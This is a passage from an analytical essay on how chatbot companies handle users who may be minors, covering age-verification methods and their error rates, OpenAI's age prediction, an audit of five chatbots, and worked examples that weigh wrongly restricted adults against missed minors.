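How a company should respond to a law depends partly on whether the law restricts a chatbot's conduct or the information it can give. Limiting what a chatbot may do to a child, such as flatter her or keep her talking for hours, usually does her little harm, so the company should comply even if it thinks the law is clumsy. But a law that keeps her from learning facts about her own body or her legal rights can harm her seriously, and the company should resist it by lawful means. It can interpret the ban narrowly, challenge it in court, and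 apply it only in the country that passed it and only to the ages it covers.

OpenAI's promise to disclose legally required omissions would help here, because a girl who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But the notice is a poor substitute for the answer, since a girl who needs emergency contraception could read it without learning that she has only a few days to take it. A government could also ban the notice.

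Even under legal pressure, the company shouldn't have the assistant give false health information, withhold emergency advice from someone whose life is in danger, or report a girl to the authorities for asking. If a government insists on any of these, the company should stop offering the service to minors there or leave the country, and accept that some young people will be worse off without it. In less extreme cases, the company can stay and omit the answer, which keeps its other help available to her, or leave to avoid helping to deny her the answer. The procedure can't settle which is better, because that depends on how much other help she would lose and whether she can ask elsewhere.

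## What should an assistant do when it does not know a user's age?

Even after a company decides which ages matter in each country, it may not know how old a particular user is. A 15-year-old may have typed a false birth year, borrowed her mother's laptop, or opened a chatbot that doesn't require an account. Some laws now require companies to determine users' ages, but every method misjudges some people. The company therefore has to decide how the assistant should behave when it may be wrong about a user's age.

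### Where information about age comes from

*User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification* (Cranor, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists four common ways to establish a user's age. A user can declare her age or verify it with a document, and a company can estimate it from her face or infer it from how she uses her account. A signal from an operating system or app store passes on an age already established in one of these ways.

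| Source | What the company learns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user's statement | An age or birth date | Nothing confirms it |
| Identity document | An exact birth date, often with a name and photograph | Some people have no suitable document or won't share one |
| Face estimate | An approximate age | Often wrong by a year or more |
| Device or app store signal | Usually only an age band | Wrong if the original age was wrong or people share the device |
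| Prediction from use | How likely the user is to be a minor | Many adults and teenagers use chatbots in similar ways |

An identity document is the most precise evidence of a user's age, but it reveals far more than the one fact a company needs. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* also points out that not everyone has what they need to prove their identity. Reusable age tokens could reduce the intrusion. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes a system in which a user would verify her age once on her own device, which would then send services only a flag such as "over 18".

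The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from faces. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that in the first round, in 2024, average errors for 13- to 16-year-olds ranged from about 2.5 to 5.2 years. By that October, the best program had reduced its average error to 1.88 years, according to the publication's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Newer programs may do better, though accuracy still varies with sex and region of birth.

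Age-estimation software lets through fewer underage people if its threshold is set above the legal age. Shops that sell alcohol often ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, and NIST has a "Challenge 25" test based on the same idea. In a later round of results, the software with the lowest false positive rate judged 1.7% of underage people to be 25 or over, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The disadvantage is that a 22-year-old who looks her age has to show identification.

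Companies often already have clues about a user's age. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report on online platforms, lists the age categories used for advertising, age data in network traffic, and the language of users' comments.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how they use the account over time, and the age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, also lists the general topics they discuss. When OpenAI isn't confident of someone's age, it defaults to the under-18 experience. Predictions can change, so an adult may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens after months of ordinary use.

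She can get out by taking a live selfie, uploading an identity document, or both, depending on her country. Persona, an outside company, checks these and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate but not the images, and then stops predicting her age.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said how accurate the system was in testing. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on the company's plans for an "adult mode" with erotic content. According to The Decoder's summary, the report found that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, the system would class about 12 million minors as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s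 planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes staff warnings that these errors could let minors reach the erotic content. OpenAI postponed the mode and may have improved the system since.

No comparable figure exists for adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from some of them. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell competing age checks, criticises chatbot companies for not publishing average error rates. The criticism is still fair, because outsiders can't judge a default without knowing how many people it is wrongly applied to.

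Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test in which several accounts registered as 19-year-olds never moved to ChatGPT's teen mode, even though testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues that a week is too long for a child to go without teen mode's protections, and wants faster detection or stronger checks at the start.

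The test can't establish an error rate because it used only a few accounts and because adults playing teenagers for a week may not produce the patterns a real teenager produces over months. But the chatbot acknowledged a stated age of 13, so the software that writes answers and the software that classifies accounts apparently don't share information.

### Five chatbots that recognised children

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested whether chatbots could work out a child's age from conversation alone, and whether they acted on it. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, without logging in. They wrote messages for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and for one teenager and one adult. Some of the children's messages stated an age or school year, while others only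 hinted at it, through a maths problem or a favourite programme. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age.

When a child's message gave an age or school year, the chatbots correctly placed her under 13 in 93% of separate chats, and in 99% of cases when earlier hints were in the same chat. They did much worse with hints alone:

| Child's age | Judged under 13 after one hint | Judged under 13 after six hints |
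|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% |
| All | 19% | 42% |

The chatbots placed the teenager between 13 and 17 in 78% of single-hint chats and the adult at 18 or over in 79%. These figures may overstate how well the chatbots can infer age, because a question about an Advanced Placement exam or a salary negotiation is a strong clue. Refusing to guess counted as an error, so some of the failures with children may have occurred because the chatbots avoided naming a young age.

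In the 720 conversations written for under-13s, no chatbot blocked the child, and only two conversations included a suggestion to involve a trusted adult. The companies' policies generally exclude children that young, and the researchers call the chatbots' behavior "willful ignorance". The phrase seems fair when a child has just typed her age, but less fair when she has given a vague hint that a chatbot interpreted only because someone asked it to guess.

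Blocking isn't always the best response either. If a nine-year-old writes that someone at home is hurting her, the assistant should tell her how to reach help before the chat closes.

### What small error rates add up to

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, and 10% of them belong to minors. Its age-prediction system correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

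| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Flagged as under 18 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Treated as adults | 10,000 | 855,000 |

The system misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. It is right about 95% of adults, but adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a third of the 135,000 people it flags are adults. On a service where only 2% of accounts belonged to minors, the same system would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three quarters of the people it flagged would be adults.

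Suppose the company makes the system more cautious, so that it catches 98% of minors but flags 15% of adults. On the original service, this would protect 8,000 more minors and restrict 90,000 more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra minor. A company that defaults to the under-18 experience when in doubt makes this kind of trade, though OpenAI's real figures could be much better or much worse.

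### Matching caution to the request

Whether 11 restricted adults are too many depends on what they lose. If the assistant won't cheer them on in a dangerous challenge, they lose almost nothing, and the extra minor may avoid a serious injury. But withholding urgent health information could harm both the adults and the minor. Someone who asks about emergency contraception needs the answer just as soon at 17 as at 19, so withholding it from minors has no benefit that would justify the harm.

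A strict diet plan falls between these cases. If giving one to a minor is nine times as harmful as withholding one from an adult, it is better to withhold the plan whenever the chance that the user is a minor exceeds 10%. In the invented example, a flagged user has a 67% chance of being a minor, so the assistant should withhold it. A user the system treats as an adult has about a 1.2% chance of being a minor, so the assistant can provide a safe plan.

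| Request from a user of unknown age | Cost of needless caution | Cost of missing a minor | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement for a dangerous challenge | Almost none | Possibly severe | Decline for everyone |
| Urgent health information | Possibly severe | Little or none | Answer everyone |
| Strict diet plan | Moderate | Serious | Withhold if signs point to a minor |
| Romantic or sexual roleplay | Loss of entertainment an adult may choose | Unacceptable | Decline without strong evidence of adulthood |

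An assistant must never take part in romantic or sexual roleplay with a minor, and about one in 87 of the users treated as adults in the example is really a minor. A company that offers such roleplay to adults should therefore require positive evidence of age rather than rely on the absence of a flag. Even with that evidence, the assistant should stop if the user says she is 15.

Some recent systems assess a user's age only when it matters. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes software that first determines whether a conversation calls for an age assessment. If it does, the software estimates whether the user is a minor, reports its confidence and identifies the evidence in the dialogue. This is better for privacy than assessing every user in every conversation. For example, an assistant does not need to know a user's age to answer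 a question about photosynthesis, because the answer is the same at 14 and 40.

When age matters, Tan and colleagues instruct their system to give most weight to what a user says outright, then to earlier statements, and least to indirect hints. That order is sensible, but the assistant should also consider what a statement would give the user access to. Someone who says she is 13 gains little by lying, so the assistant should apply the teenage rules at once, even on an adult's account. A claim to be 25 deserves less weight when it would give access to something dangerous for a minor. The assistant will sometimes mistake a parent quoting her daughter for the daughter, so users need an easy way to correct it.

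### Why errors cluster near the line

Age-estimation software rarely mistakes a 10-year-old for an adult, but it can easily mistake a 17-year-old for one. NIST reports errors separately by age, which shows a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide.

The 1.88-year average error gives a rough idea of the problem for a line at 16. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the software would judge someone to be on the wrong side of the line about this often:

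| True age | Chance of landing on the wrong side of 16 |
|---|---|
| 10 | Under 1% |
| 13 | 10% |
| 15 | 34% |
| 17 | 34% |
| 20 | 4% |

The audit of five chatbots found a similar pattern around age 13. The chatbots recognised 5-year-olds from hints far more often than they recognised 11-year-olds, though the younger children's spelling probably explains some of the difference.

Adding a cutoff at 16 to the one at 18 would create a tier only two years wide. Under the same assumptions, the software would place a user who is exactly 17 in the younger tier 34% of the time and among adults 34% of the time, so it would put her in the right tier only about a third of the time. With a single teenage tier, it would treat her as a minor about two thirds of the time.

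An identity document would show a user's age, but many 15- and 16-year-olds have no driving licence, and a company should hesitate to collect children's passports to decide which of two sets of teenage rules to apply. Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, so mistaking one for the other currently changes little. That mistake would matter if the rules changed at 16, and a company shouldn't make access to anything important depend on an age estimate this imprecise.

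### Adults in the teenage tier

OpenAI says that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and acknowledges that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy. Adults whom the system flags as teenagers can accept the teenage rules or send a photograph to Persona, a company they may never have heard of. Persona's seven-day limit on keeping photographs reduces the risk of a leak, but someone who talks to ChatGPT about her depression may still not want to link a photograph of her face to her account. The burden may also fall unevenly, because the system considers conversation topics and could misclassify a middle-school teacher or a parent who helps with homework.

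Adults restricted to the teenage tier lose much less if the assistant still explains contraception and drug risks fully than if it refuses to discuss them. A default for the whole account is also easy to explain and doesn't depend on the assistant judging each request correctly. But it applies the same degree of doubt to erotica and diet plans, which the earlier arithmetic doesn't justify.

The more drastic a company's response to a suspected minor, the more evidence it should require. According to Singapore Law Watch, Anthropic analyses users' activity for signs that they are under 18 and disables the accounts of those it identifies. An adult mistaken for a minor could lose access to her work, which is much worse than receiving gentler answers.

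According to the Age Verification Providers Association, at least one widely used platform takes a gentler approach, restricting new accounts until conversations suggest that the user is probably an adult. Users don't have to show documents, but those who rarely use the service could stay restricted for a long time, and everyone else has to accept that the company is studying their conversations.

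A company can at least store less information about a user's age. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) suggests giving a chatbot a general description of a child's stage of development instead of a birth date, and letting parents see and correct it. For a user of unknown age, "probably a teenager" would be enough, and users should be able to correct the description themselves.

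### Protecting everyone, and losing some of them

If a protection applies to everyone, misjudging a user's age can't remove it. Under a universal ban on encouraging emotional dependence, the 10,000 missed minors in the example would still be protected, and the 45,000 misjudged adults would lose nothing of value. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) favours a similar approach, with rules that target design features instead of content, and defaults that respect privacy.

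The company would then need age checks only for the few things that adults may reasonably want and minors shouldn't have. If one in ten of the misjudged adults ever asked for any of them, 4,500 adults would face a check instead of 45,000. Checking at the moment of the request ties proof of identity to something the user may consider private, but an age token that reveals only "over 18" would largely avoid this.

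Any restriction may also drive young users to a service with fewer safeguards. Singapore Law Watch predicts that users will migrate to the least restricted chatbots if companies don't check ages consistently, and notes that anyone can start a conversation with Gemini without a Google account. According to The Next Web, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, made a related argument for having a teen product, saying that teenagers will use AI either way and that the alternative is less safe.

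The evidence that age checks drive users elsewhere comes mostly from services other than chatbots. NYU CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* describes research showing that after American laws required age checks for pornography, some users evaded the checks and others went elsewhere. Teenagers may be less willing to give up a chatbot that helps with their homework, and nobody seems to have measured how many leave after a company places them in a teenage tier.

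A restriction could do more harm than good even if fairly few teenagers leave because of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it halves the harm to those who stay, while those who leave face three times the original harm elsewhere. Total harm then rises if more than a fifth of them leave. A company could estimate how many leave by counting the accounts that go inactive after the restriction begins, though it wouldn't know where their owners had gone. Refusing to answer ordinary questions about sex or drugs seems more likely to send teenagers elsewhere than refusing to praise a dangerous fast.
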